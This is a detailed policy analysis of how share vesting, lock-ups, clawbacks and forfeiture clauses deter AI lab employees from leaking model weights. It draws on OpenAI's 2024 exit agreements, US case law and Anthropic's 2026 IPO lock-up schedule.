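A lock-up stops staff from selling vested shares, so its effect on leaks depends on how much those shares add to the expected loss from leaking. Rearranging the formula, each dollar of vested shares adds d + qc(1 − d) to that loss. In the example, that is 10 cents if the company cannot take the shares back and 55 cents if it can.

A lock-up therefore deters much only if the company can take back vested shares or a leak would sharply lower the share price. Whether a company can lawfully take back vested shares depends on its share terms. If it can't, the $6 million of vested shares adds $600,000 to the engineer's expected loss if a leak lowers the price by 10%, $3 million if it halves the price, and only $60,000 if it lowers the price by 1%.

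The assumed 10% may well be too high. At a company worth $1.75 trillion, it would mean a loss of $175 billion, which is much more than any lab is known to have spent on training a model. Investors might also care little about a leak if the company was about to release a better model. But they might fear lawsuits or new regulation if someone used the leaked model to cause serious harm.

If the engineer sells the weights secretly, the share price doesn't fall, because investors never learn of the sale. In that case, a lock-up adds nothing to the engineer's expected loss unless the company can take back vested shares. Yet secret sales are the leaks most likely to be motivated by money.

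The figures for c = 1 assume that the company cannot recover the proceeds of a share sale, but some clawbacks cover them. Under such a clawback, the engineer who has sold $6 million of shares still faces an expected loss of $6.7 million, compared with $7.0 million before selling, so a lock-up would again add little. A lock-up makes the biggest difference when the company can recover shares but not the cash from selling them.

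Better detection can raise an engineer's expected loss from leaking about as much as a clawback can. If the chance of identifying the leaker rises from 50% to 90%, the engineer's expected loss rises from $4.3 million to $6.9 million without a clawback. The same improvement also raises the expected loss for people who have no shares left, from $1.5 million to $2.7 million.

How quickly the company identifies the leaker also matters, because shares may vest in the meantime. Google found most of Ding's uploads more than seven months after the last of them, so any shares due to vest in between would have become his.

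Banks have the same problem with misconduct that takes years to surface. *Performance Bonds for Bankers* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by two New York Fed economists, noted that bankers' deferred equity typically vests over three years, which limits how much a bank can revoke. It proposed also holding back some pay as cash for five years, then letting it vest over the next five.

The economists applied their deferred-cash scheme to Wells Fargo, where staff had opened more than 1.5 million unauthorized accounts. Two executives forfeited unvested equity worth about $60 million, equal to roughly a third of the bank's $185 million fine. If the scheme had been running since 2005, the two would have had about $140 million in deferred cash by 2015. A reader objected that many of the people who make risky decisions stay only a few years, and the economists conceded that new staff would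 not yet have much cash held back. AI labs would have the same problem, since their researchers change jobs often.

### The employee's share of the company's loss

Companies give staff shares partly so that they will care about the company's value. But our engineer's $10 million holding is only about one part in 175,000 of a company worth $1.75 trillion. If a leak wiped $175 billion off the company's value, the engineer would lose $1 million. Someone who could make $2 million from the leak would still come out ahead if the fall in the share price were the only cost.

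The share price also leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. If criminals use a leaked model to harm people, that harm affects shareholders only if customers, courts or regulators blame the company.

Ownership alone therefore gives staff little financial reason to protect the weights. Most of the deterrence in the example comes from forfeiture and the other penalties, which apply only if the company identifies the leaker.

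### Unvested shares and the decision to leave

There is good evidence that unvested equity makes people more likely to stay in a job. This evidence is hard to collect because companies may grant more unvested equity to the people they most fear losing. A simple comparison could then show that staff with more unvested equity are no less likely to leave.

Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, avoided this problem by studying a change in accounting rules. A US standard adopted in December 2004 required companies to record stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. To avoid the expense, 723 companies let their executives' existing options vest at once. This brought chief executives' vesting forward by an average of 19 months. A chief executive who left could keep an extra $0.8 million of options, about a year's equity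 pay.

The deadline depended on when a company's fiscal year ended, which had nothing to do with whether its executives wanted to leave. Companies with fiscal years ending between June and December had to act in 2005, while those with years ending between January and May had until 2006. Departures rose first in the 2005 group and a year later in the 2006 group. The economists estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options that vested early raised the rate of voluntary departures from 5% to 21.2% among chief executives, and from 8.8% to 21.3% among a wider group of top executives.

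In an earlier draft from 2015, Jochem and colleagues also looked at outside board members, who held little unvested equity, and found no similar rise in departures. This makes it less likely that some other change at these companies drove executives away. They also warned that the effect might differ in size at companies that didn't let options vest early because of the new rule. AI engineers differ from chief executives in many ways, but they can probably find another job even more easily.

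Unvested equity mostly seems to postpone the departure of ordinary staff. *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) found that employees with options were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date, and that the options had delayed their departure by three to five months. *The Option to Quit* (2018), a study of companies that grant options widely among their staff, found that turnover falls while the options are vesting and then rises by about the same amount.

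This helps explain Alfozan's alleged remark about waiting for his stock to vest. People with ordinary reasons for leaving make the same calculation. Angela Ahrendts announced in 2013 that she was leaving Burberry to join Apple, but she stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million grant had vested.

Such delays also cause departures to cluster after vesting dates. If thefts cluster around departures, as CERT's cases suggest, they may also be more common after vesting dates, though none of the studies of these delays covered theft.

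The timing of vesting can also affect how people behave while they stay at a company. Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied the same change in accounting rules and found that chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and later sold more equity. Cutting investment is legal, though, and very different from stealing a model.

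### Pay and theft in convenience stores

Direct evidence on whether better pay reduces theft comes from workplaces very unlike an AI lab. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, Chen and Sandino (2012) used two datasets on American convenience stores to examine whether employee theft varied with how a store's wages compared to its competitors'. They estimated theft from missing cash and stock. Stores that paid relatively well lost less, even after the researchers controlled for differences in staff, monitoring and the local economy, and their workers were also less likely to steal stock together.

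According to The Journalist's Resource, a raise of $1 an hour at one mid-sized chain would cost $16,285 a year and prevent $6,362 of employee theft, or 39% of the cost. An employer would need to recover the rest through lower turnover or better work.

Chen and Sandino suggested that well-paid workers want to keep their jobs or feel they owe their employer something, and that higher wages may attract more honest applicants. Only the wish to keep the job fits the bond model. If the other two explanations also matter, a lab that treats its staff well may get some protection that lasts after they sell their shares.

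The study can't prove that higher wages reduced employee theft. Customers may have taken some of the missing stock, and stores that pay well may also be better run in ways the data did not capture.

Even if higher wages did reduce theft in shops, the result may not carry over to model weights. In the University of Illinois' *Higher retail wages correlate with lower levels of employee theft*, Chen said the result was likely to apply to businesses where the rewards of stealing "are not disproportionately high relative to potential wage premiums." A shop worker can take some cash or a few cartons of cigarettes, but an engineer might be able to take weights worth more than a lifetime's pay.

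Earlier research, also described by The Journalist's Resource, found that theft rose when an employer cut pay by 15%. A fall in the share price is a kind of pay cut for people who earn much of their income in stock, and it also reduces what they would lose by leaking. If the invented engineer's shares halved in price for reasons unrelated to any leak, the expected loss from leaking would fall from $4.3 million to $2.9 million, and the engineer might feel cheated at the same time.

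### Motives and beliefs outside the formula

An employee who wants everyone to have the weights weighs their equity against that goal rather than against a payment. They might even leak under their own name, knowing they would be sure to lose the $7.6 million in the example. Aschenbrenner says he gave up a smaller sum to keep his freedom to speak, and others might give up more. A larger grant will deter some people with these motives, but probably not the most committed.

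A state can also use threats instead of money. If it threatens an engineer's parents, most engineers would put their parents' safety ahead of their shares. Martin and Mercer (2025) argued in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which covers insider risk from both people and AI systems, that the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a hostile intelligence agency. An engineer who is being threatened needs a safe way to ask the company for help, and may not ask if they could lose their job and shares by doing so.

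Very harsh forfeiture terms could help a blackmailer. Suppose an engineer once sent a confidential document to a friend and would forfeit $10 million if the company found out. Anyone who knows about it can threaten to tell the company. The engineer also has less reason to stop at one document, since they would lose no more shares for a second or more serious leak. Economists have long made the same point about criminal law, where punishing a small theft as severely as a large one gives thieves no reason to keep their thefts small. Dickens and colleagues suggested that employers could make the amount forfeited depend on the seriousness of the offense.

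Rivals can remove much of the deterrent that equity provides, because companies that recruit senior engineers often compensate them for the shares they give up. This puts the engineer in much the same position as someone who was resigning anyway. A cautious rival would withdraw its offer to avoid a lawsuit if it learned that a recruit had brought stolen files, but a startup abroad, like the one that courted Ding, might not.

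Everything in the formula also depends on how likely the employee thinks they are to get caught, whatever the true odds. If the engineer thinks the chance is 10% when it is 50%, they will put their expected loss at $1.7 million instead of $4.3 million. A full clawback would raise the engineer's estimate by only about $500,000. People who think they are cleverer than the security team will discount almost any penalty, so a lab gains more by making sure staff know it catches people than by increasing the penalties.

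Someone with $40 million in the bank may not much mind losing another $4 million, but may not be tempted by a $2 million bribe either. A lab also has more reason to sue a rich leaker, because an engineer who has just sold $6 million of shares can pay damages that one with no savings couldn't. If the lab could recover half of that money in court, the engineer's expected loss after selling would be $5.2 million instead of $3.7 million. Selling shares leaves staff with less to forfeit, but it also gives them cash that the lab could recover, provided they haven't spent it or moved it abroad.

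## Writing forfeiture and clawback terms

In the example of the hypothetical engineer, the expected loss from leaking rose from $4.3 million to $7.0 million when the company had the right to take back vested shares. OpenAI claimed such a right for years but says it never used it. It gave up the right in May 2024, within a week of the first news report about it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose all the equity they had already earned. The reporter, Kelsey Piper, wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

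OpenAI staff held their profit units through a company called Aestas. In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and employers often offer severance pay in exchange. OpenAI offered only the right to keep units that employees had already earned. Its release also included a promise, with no end date, not to disparage the company, its officers or its investors. Employees had to keep the terms secret permanently from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family.

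If OpenAI could prove a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal fees. The same remedy covered disclosing confidential information and criticizing the company, so a former employee who sold training code faced the same loss as one who insulted the company on a podcast. The release still let staff give information to government agencies and use labor rights they could not legally sign away.

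In two cases that Vox reviewed, employees had only seven days to sign the papers, far less than 60. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative insisted on a signature within the seven days. Another employee heard that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

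Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on May 18 in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

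Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published documents that he and Kwon had signed. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. In April 2023, Altman had signed the agreement governing Aestas, once for the company that managed it and twice under a power of attorney for its members. The documents show that the power to cancel equity was in the main share agreement and wasn't just a threat added to the exit paperwork. Altman's signatures don't prove that he knew about this clause, because chief executives sign many long documents without reading them.

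On May 23 OpenAI sent its former employees a memo. CNBC (2024) reported that the company promised in it not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the terms on disparagement or recruiting colleagues. OpenAI made an exception for people whose non-disparagement terms were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize them. That may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees rather than all of them.

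### What the share agreement allowed

The exit letter relied on OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which let OpenAI remove a holder for "Cause", or if it decided in good faith that keeping the person as a full member would be materially adverse to its interests. OpenAI could then reduce the person's units to zero, including vested ones, and demand back money Aestas had already paid out on them.

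Disclosing confidential information was a separate ground for removal, but the clause on reducing units to zero did not list it. Even a proven leak was therefore not enough by itself to cancel someone's vested units, although OpenAI could cancel them if it considered the person's membership harmful to its business. Otherwise, it would have had to argue that the leak was also Cause.

The agreement also let OpenAI buy out any former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Former employees told CNBC that they had reported each grant to the tax authorities as worth $0 when they received it, and they asked whether OpenAI could buy their units for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never canceled vested equity or required anyone to sell at $0, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

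### Shutting people out of share sales

A private company can make shares nearly worthless to their owner without taking them, by blocking their sale. The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide who could sell in a tender offer, how much and at what price. After one former employee refused to sign the exit papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new ones in which it dropped the threat to cancel his units but, Vox reported, warned that anyone who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers.

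OpenAI already treated former staff worse in these sales. CNBC found that former staff could sell no more than $2 million in at least two tender offers, compared with $10 million for current staff, and that they usually had to wait months longer. Former staff who had joined competitors had to sell in separate private deals. OpenAI also let people take part only if it judged that they were complying with company policies.

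OpenAI had a good reason for at least one of these rules. The law requires a company to give certain information to all buyers and sellers in a tender offer. OpenAI's disclosures had included unannounced details of its negotiations with Microsoft, which it did not want a rival's employees to read. That does not explain why someone who had left for a university could sell only a fifth as much as a former colleague.

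OpenAI dropped most of these terms in June 2024. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), it gave current and former staff the same limit on share sales, let former staff working for competitors take part, and promised not to enforce the forced buyouts. Current staff still come first if people want to sell more than investors have agreed to buy. Fortune reported that about 400 current and former employees became eligible that December to sell shares to SoftBank at $210 each.

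OpenAI's promise not to take vested equity may be broader than it needed to be. In May 2024 the company said it "never will take away vested equity", with no exception for theft. Taken literally, the promise lets an engineer who steals the weights keep every share that vested before the company found out. OpenAI could have promised never to take shares over criticism or unsigned paperwork, while keeping the right to take them from a proven thief.

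### Terms at SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX has kept much stronger powers, at least on paper. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, and could pay $0 for them if it had fired the person for cause. It could also bar staff from share sales if they committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broke its written policies. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, so these terms now matter to xAI's engineers too, unless SpaceX has since changed them.

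*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its equity plans and severance terms with its IPO papers in October 2026, and that employees lose one class of voting stock if they join a competitor. This appears to be the Class E stock, which, according to Anthropic's prospectus, carries a few limited votes and no right to any money. If so, an engineer who leaves for a rival would lose a say in some company decisions but nothing they could have sold.

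| Terms | What can trigger a loss | What the employee can lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 agreement | Cause, harm to the company's interests, or no signed release within 60 days | All units, and money already paid out on them |
| OpenAI, promises since mid-2024 | Leaving | Unvested shares only |
| SpaceX, as reported in 2024 | Leaving, dismissal for cause, dishonesty or a breach of policy | Vested shares, sometimes for $0, and access to share sales |
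| Anthropic, Class E stock | Joining a competitor | Votes |

OpenAI and xAI have also made it easier for new staff to keep some equity if they lose their jobs, by moving away from vesting cliffs. OpenAI's 2023 agreement still had a one-year cliff, followed by monthly vesting for three years.

Dropping the cliff weakens deterrence only slightly. Suppose the invented lab's engineer, with 48,000 units vesting over four years, loses the job after nine months. With a one-year cliff, the engineer forfeits all 48,000. Without one, the engineer keeps 9,000 and forfeits 39,000, or 81% of the grant. Dropping the cliff also gives staff one less reason to distrust the company, which can no longer save a quarter of a grant by dismissing someone in their 51st week. Aschenbrenner's dismissal might have looked less suspicious to colleagues if his shares had been vesting every month.

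### Choosing the trigger

A forfeiture term has to define the conduct that triggers it. A criminal conviction is the easiest trigger to defend, because a jury has found the facts beyond reasonable doubt, but it can take years. A jury convicted Ding almost three years after his last large uploads. The judge then overturned the economic espionage convictions, which were half of the total, so a company that had tied forfeiture to economic espionage alone would have had to give the shares back.

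A conviction may also be for a crime the clause doesn't cover. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, so a clause limited to trade secret theft would not apply to him even if a jury convicts him. A finding by a civil court or an arbitrator is usually a better trigger, because it requires only proof that the theft is more likely than not, and the company can start the case without waiting for a prosecutor.

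Breach of confidence covers far more conduct. A clause based on it would apply to someone who sold the weights, but could also apply to Aschenbrenner, who says he sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers. "Cause" can be wider still. Companies usually define it as a list that runs from serious crimes to material breaches of policy, and let the board decide whether an employee has done something on it.

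Letting the board decide is quick, but the company then judges a case in which it stands to gain millions of dollars. An independent arbitrator removes most of that conflict. The company can still dismiss the employee in the meantime, which ends vesting and gives the arbitrator time to decide what happens to the equity that has already vested.

### Deciding what the company can take, and for how long

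Unvested shares are the simplest to forfeit because the company hasn't handed them over yet. It cancels them, and an employee who objects has to sue. Vested shares are often in the employee's own brokerage account, so the company has to sue if the employee won't return them.

Money from shares already sold is harder to recover, partly because of tax. In California, tax can take roughly half of a large grant. If an engineer received $6 million of shares and paid $3 million in tax, a demand for the full $6 million would be twice what the engineer kept. A term that claims only the after-tax amount is fairer, and the company is more likely to collect it.

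The right to recover shares also has to last long enough for the company to discover the theft. Google found most of Ding's uploads only after he had resigned, so a right that ended with his employment would have expired too early. OpenAI's 2023 agreement dealt with such delays by treating the person as if they had left immediately after the misconduct, so they had to return anything they received later. Another lab could use the same method in a much narrower clause.

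A clawback right that never expires would leave honest former staff unsure whether they own their shares. Three years after departure is a reasonable limit. Federal trade secret law also gives companies three years to sue, although that period starts only when they discover the theft or should have discovered it.

### What courts allow

Most frontier lab staff in the United States work in California, where employers may not take back wages they have already paid. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule to shares in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009). Schachter, a stockbroker, had taken part of his pay in discounted shares that would vest after two years. He resigned before then and lost the shares and the pay he had put into them. The court ruled for Citigroup because he had not stayed long enough to earn the shares.

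The decision makes it fairly safe for companies in California to have employees forfeit unvested shares. It also suggests that vested shares are hard to take, since an employee who has met every condition has earned them. The law isn't entirely settled. A federal appeals court held in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999) that stock options were not wages for this purpose, so IBM could pursue a former employee's profits after he joined a competitor. But the court also relied on a narrow reading of California's ban on restraining competition, which the California Supreme Court rejected in 2008.

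California law voids almost any contract that stops someone from doing lawful work. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a company could not end a retired employee's pension as a penalty for joining a competitor. A California lab that took an engineer's vested shares because he moved to a rival would probably lose in court for the same reason. Class E stock may avoid the problem because the engineer loses no money.

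Delaware's courts enforce these terms much more readily. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (January 2024), a financial firm withheld deferred payments from six former partners who went to competitors. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced the agreement without asking whether the restriction was reasonable, because the partners had agreed to the terms and were still free to compete if they gave up the money. In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, that December, a car parts supplier sued a former plant manager to recover the proceeds of shares he had already sold. The court extended its earlier reasoning to restricted stock units at an ordinary company.

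Many AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, but that won't necessarily help them against staff in California, where employees can usually void a contract term that imposes another state's law unless their own lawyer negotiated it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission voted to ban noncompete agreements, which might have restricted these terms nationwide. One lawyer told CNBC that OpenAI's treatment of former staff at rivals left a "plausible argument" for future litigation on that issue. A judge in Texas struck the ban down before it took effect.

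All of these cases concern people who left or competed, not theft. California's ban protects lawful work, so it should not protect someone who steals weights. Courts can still strike down a very broad confidentiality clause. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court rejected terms so broad that they effectively barred a trader from working in his field.

A court might also reject a forfeiture as a penalty if it bears no relation to the harm. California's Civil Code lets judges relieve someone from a forfeiture if they compensate the other side, unless they broke their duty through fraud, gross negligence or a deliberate act, such as selling the weights. An engineer who mistakenly sends a file to the wrong person could ask for this relief. Whistleblower rules void terms that would punish someone for reporting to a regulator, whichever state's law applies.

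### Why the federal clawback rule misses engineers

US law already requires listed companies to have a clawback policy. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022, a company that corrects serious errors in its accounts must recover any extra pay its executives received in the previous three financial years because the figures were too high. This applies even if the executives did nothing wrong.

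A leak of weights does not change a company's past accounts, so it would not trigger this rule. The rule also covers only executive officers, and only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. Engineers are not executive officers, and their shares normally vest over time. A newly listed lab's clawback policy will therefore not cover leaks unless its board adds terms that do.

### Damages and injunctions

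A company can sue a leaker for trade secret theft whatever its share terms are. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court can order the return of stolen files, forbid their use and award damages for the company's loss and the thief's gain. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can also award extra damages of up to twice that amount.

An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) works best while one person still has the only copy, and would be of little use once strangers had downloaded the weights. xAI obtained an early order of this kind against Li. The Act also stops judges from barring people from a new job merely because of what they know.

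Damages can be far larger than a grant of shares, but the company has to collect them. Google paid Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on its self-driving car project, about $120 million before he left and founded a startup that Uber bought. Arbitrators found that he had broken his contract, partly by recruiting colleagues. A court confirmed a $179 million award to Google in 2020, and he filed for bankruptcy the same day. He separately pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret.

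Forfeiture of unvested shares avoids this problem, since the company doesn't need to find the employee's money or put a price on the harm. The advantage is smaller with vested shares because the company may have to sue to recover them, although it needs to prove only that the employee did what the contract forbids. It can ask the same court for damages, and a judge would probably subtract the value of the recovered shares so that the company isn't paid twice for the same loss.

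### One clause drafted two ways

Suppose the invented lab wants to be able to take back vested shares, and its lawyers offer two versions. The narrow version reads:

> If a court or arbitrator finds that you knowingly took or released model weights without permission, you lose all your shares, vested and unvested, and must repay the after-tax proceeds of any you have sold.

The broad version reads:

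> If the Compensation Committee determines that you have engaged in detrimental conduct, including any breach of confidentiality, it may cancel all your shares, vested and unvested, and recover the proceeds of any you have sold.

The engineer from the earlier example has $4 million of unvested shares and $6 million of vested ones. Under the broad clause, the expected loss from leaking the weights is $7.0 million. The narrow clause deters somewhat less, because the company may identify the leaker but fail to prove the leak. If it can prove four in five cases, the engineer's expected loss is about $6.5 million. If it can prove only half, the expected loss is still about $5.7 million, compared with $4.3 million if the company cannot take vested shares.

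Suppose a colleague with the same shares wants to show a safety document to an outside researcher, and thinks there is a 10% chance the company will treat this as a serious breach. Under the broad clause, the colleague could lose all $10 million, so the expected loss is $1 million. Under the narrow clause, the company could still dismiss the colleague, but the colleague would lose only the unvested $4 million, so the expected loss is $400,000.

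The broad clause therefore adds about $500,000 to the cost of stealing weights and $600,000 to the cost of sharing the document. These figures depend on invented probabilities. Very few employees will ever consider stealing weights, but many will at some point wonder whether they may discuss their work with an outsider, and the broad clause mostly affects them. A California court is also more likely to reject it.

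The lab's lawyers could reasonably object that the clause is too narrow because it wouldn't cover an engineer who stole the training code or hid a recorder in a conference room. They could add those acts by name and still require an independent finding. For lesser breaches, the company can dismiss the employee and keep the unvested shares, which is already a severe penalty for most people. This follows Dickens and colleagues' advice to make the loss depend on the seriousness of the offense.

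Even the narrow clause might fail in California, because it takes shares that the employee has already earned. It would be safer to delay when staff earn their shares. The lab could hold back each batch for a year after its normal vesting date and release it only if the employee has not stolen anything. If $2 million of the engineer's vested shares came from the past year, the delay would raise the expected loss from $4.3 million to $5.2 million without any clawback. Under *Schachter*, the lab has a good argument that such shares are still unearned. But recruits may see the delay as a longer vesting schedule, and OpenAI and xAI have been letting staff vest sooner.

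The lab also needs to stop a suspect from selling everything while the arbitrator considers the case. It could freeze the suspect's shares for 90 days and require the arbitrator's approval for any extension. Without a time limit, the lab could keep the suspect from selling for years without proving anything, much as OpenAI could when it chose who took part in its tender offers.

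## Planning share sales, the IPO and the lock-up

The banks that run an IPO ask for lock-ups to protect the share price, because only a small part of the company's stock trades at first. Employees have often already promised the company not to sell, through a clause in their share grant called a market standoff.

Investors can read the release dates in the prospectus. *Shares Eligible For Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's guide to drafting that section, says the section is meant to show when more shares may reach the market, since those sales could lower the price. The banks can usually waive a lock-up early, and they have no reason to consider who has access to the model weights when they do.

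A lock-up doesn't keep anyone in their job, because it applies equally to people who have left. An engineer who resigns during a lock-up keeps their vested shares and can generally sell them on the same day as former colleagues. Vested shares also add little to a leaker's expected loss unless the company can take them back. Any protection a lock-up gives the weights is a side effect and probably small. Lock-up expiry dates still matter to a security team, because many people become free to sell, and perhaps to quit, at the same time.

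### Share sales before the IPO

Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares privately over the five years to June 2026, according to HR Reporter. The article's headline wrongly attributed the whole sum to staff. Adding OpenAI's later buyback, in August, would bring the total to about $21 billion.

Anthropic has held fewer sales than OpenAI. It first bought back shares in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion. A second sale, in early 2026, valued the company at $350 billion, the same as in the funding round it was negotiating, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that outside investors were to buy the shares, and that current and former staff with at least a year's service could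 sell.

Staff sold so few shares that some investors could spend only a fraction of the money they had set aside, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). At the IPO price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, more than three times its valuation in the tender offer. The price per share rose less than the valuation because the company issued new shares in between, but a share sold in the spring would still have fetched more than twice as much in November.

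Most staff probably sell shares to buy houses and pay tax, so a large sale is a poor warning sign, despite the Li case. A security team that investigated every large seller would find almost nothing, and staff would learn to keep their plans secret.

Changing the rules of the sale is a better intervention. A limit per person, like the $30 million in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, stops the largest holders from selling everything at once. Regular sales also help, because nobody has to treat each one as the last chance for a year. Letting former staff sell on the same terms as current staff, which OpenAI once refused to do, helps too. An engineer who has lost interest in the company, or whose loyalties have changed, can then leave and give up their access without losing the chance to sell.

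Some shareholders find buyers without the company's help. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a shell company that pools investors' money to buy a single stake. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), Anthropic said in May 2026 that it did not permit SPVs to buy its stock, but many claimed to have access, and some had filed papers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some had signed private contracts with authorized holders, which Axios called nearly impossible for a company to police. Axios expected Anthropic to do little about them because a legal fight could delay the IPO.

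An employee who signed such a contract could receive cash while still appearing in the company's records as a shareholder. A fall in the share price would then hurt the buyer rather than the employee. A lab that relies on its staff's shares to deter leaks can't be sure that they still bear the risk of losing them.

### Anthropic's lock-up, release by release

Anthropic's amended filing of November 17, 2026 sets out 23 releases of locked-up shares over a year. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That is more than the 13.4 billion existing shares because it includes shares the company may issue later for options, restricted stock units and convertible notes.

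| Date | Shares that may come free | Running total | Part of all locked shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million | 315 million | 2% |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million | 618 million | 4% |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million | 921 million | 6% |
| January 19 | 353 million | 1.27 billion | 8% |
| February 2 | 353 million | 1.63 billion | 10% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 21% |
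| Last release before day 180 | About 0.4 billion | 3.7 billion | 24% |
| May 17, 2027 (day 180) | All remaining staff shares | | |
| November 18, 2027 | All remaining co-founder shares | | 100% |

The first-day release covered directors and officers other than the founders, as well as current and former employees and consultants. At $83 a share, the 315 million shares released were worth about $26 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that the group could sell no more than 10% of its locked shares that day. If the 315 million shares are that 10%, the group holds about 3.15 billion, of which roughly 2.8 billion are options and restricted stock units.

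About a third of the group's total is restricted stock units, none of which had vested when the shares were priced, so nobody could have sold them on the first day, whatever the lock-up allowed. A recent hire who holds mostly units has to wait for them to vest, and some will vest only after the lock-up ends. The early release was worth much more to people who joined years ago and own shares or vested options.

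How much staff can sell on the next four dates is less clear. EconoTimes describes those releases as "other restricted shares", while MarketWatch reports that they include Class A and Class N stock. Class N belongs mainly to Anthropic's strategic business partners, so at least some of these releases are for outside investors. Unless a large part of these releases goes to staff, many staff shares will unlock together on or shortly before May 17.

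More than three-quarters of the locked shares stay locked for at least the customary 180 days, although the schedule starts releasing shares early. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had earlier reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual and letting existing shareholders sell in the IPO itself. Anthropic provided for such sales in its registration statement.

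The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed that Friday at $88.30. MarketWatch counted 857 million shares traded on the first day but noted that nobody could tell how many came from staff. By December 4 the price was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, or roughly $120. Shares that an employee had held since that Friday had gained more than a third in two weeks. So far the share price has changed what staff stand to lose by more than the lock-up has, since the first-day release let them sell at most a tenth of their holdings.

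### SpaceX, Cerebras and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 at $135 a share, which valued it at $1.77 trillion. Its lock-up also ends in stages. The first release, later that summer, more than doubled the number of publicly traded shares, and another 12.9 billion were due to be released by mid-2027, according to The Standard. By comparison, Anthropic's first-day release equaled only about 28% of the shares sold in its IPO. xAI engineers who hold SpaceX stock have been able to anticipate its release dates since June.

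Cerebras, which makes AI chips, also let its insiders sell in stages. Six months after its IPO, the shares had fallen sharply, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Early releases let staff sell, but staff still have to guess when to do it. Those who guess wrong are left with less to lose and perhaps a grievance, and a lab should expect both after a bad year for its stock.

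OpenAI has not gone public. It filed draft IPO papers confidentially in June 2026 but had not announced a date by August, according to *IPO前再套现*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site. Also in August, Сарычева wrote in *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд* that the listing might slip to 2027. At the end of October, OpenAI was still raising private money but had cut its target by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

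OpenAI's staff therefore still depend on the company to arrange a sale, so OpenAI has more control over the timing than Anthropic will have after May.

### Preset trading plans

In July 2026 Anthropic was considering requiring all staff to sell their shares through preset trading plans, Reuters reported, citing The Information. This would be stricter than the usual trading windows. Typically only top executives and some finance and legal staff use such plans.

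It is unclear whether Anthropic went ahead with the requirement, which would be very unusual for a large company. Even for directors and senior executives, only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage trading solely through these plans, according to figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn, cited by 董 in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said that more companies were thinking of extending the plans to ordinary staff, particularly startups that develop a lot of confidential technology. The drawback, she said, is that employees can no longer trade when they like.

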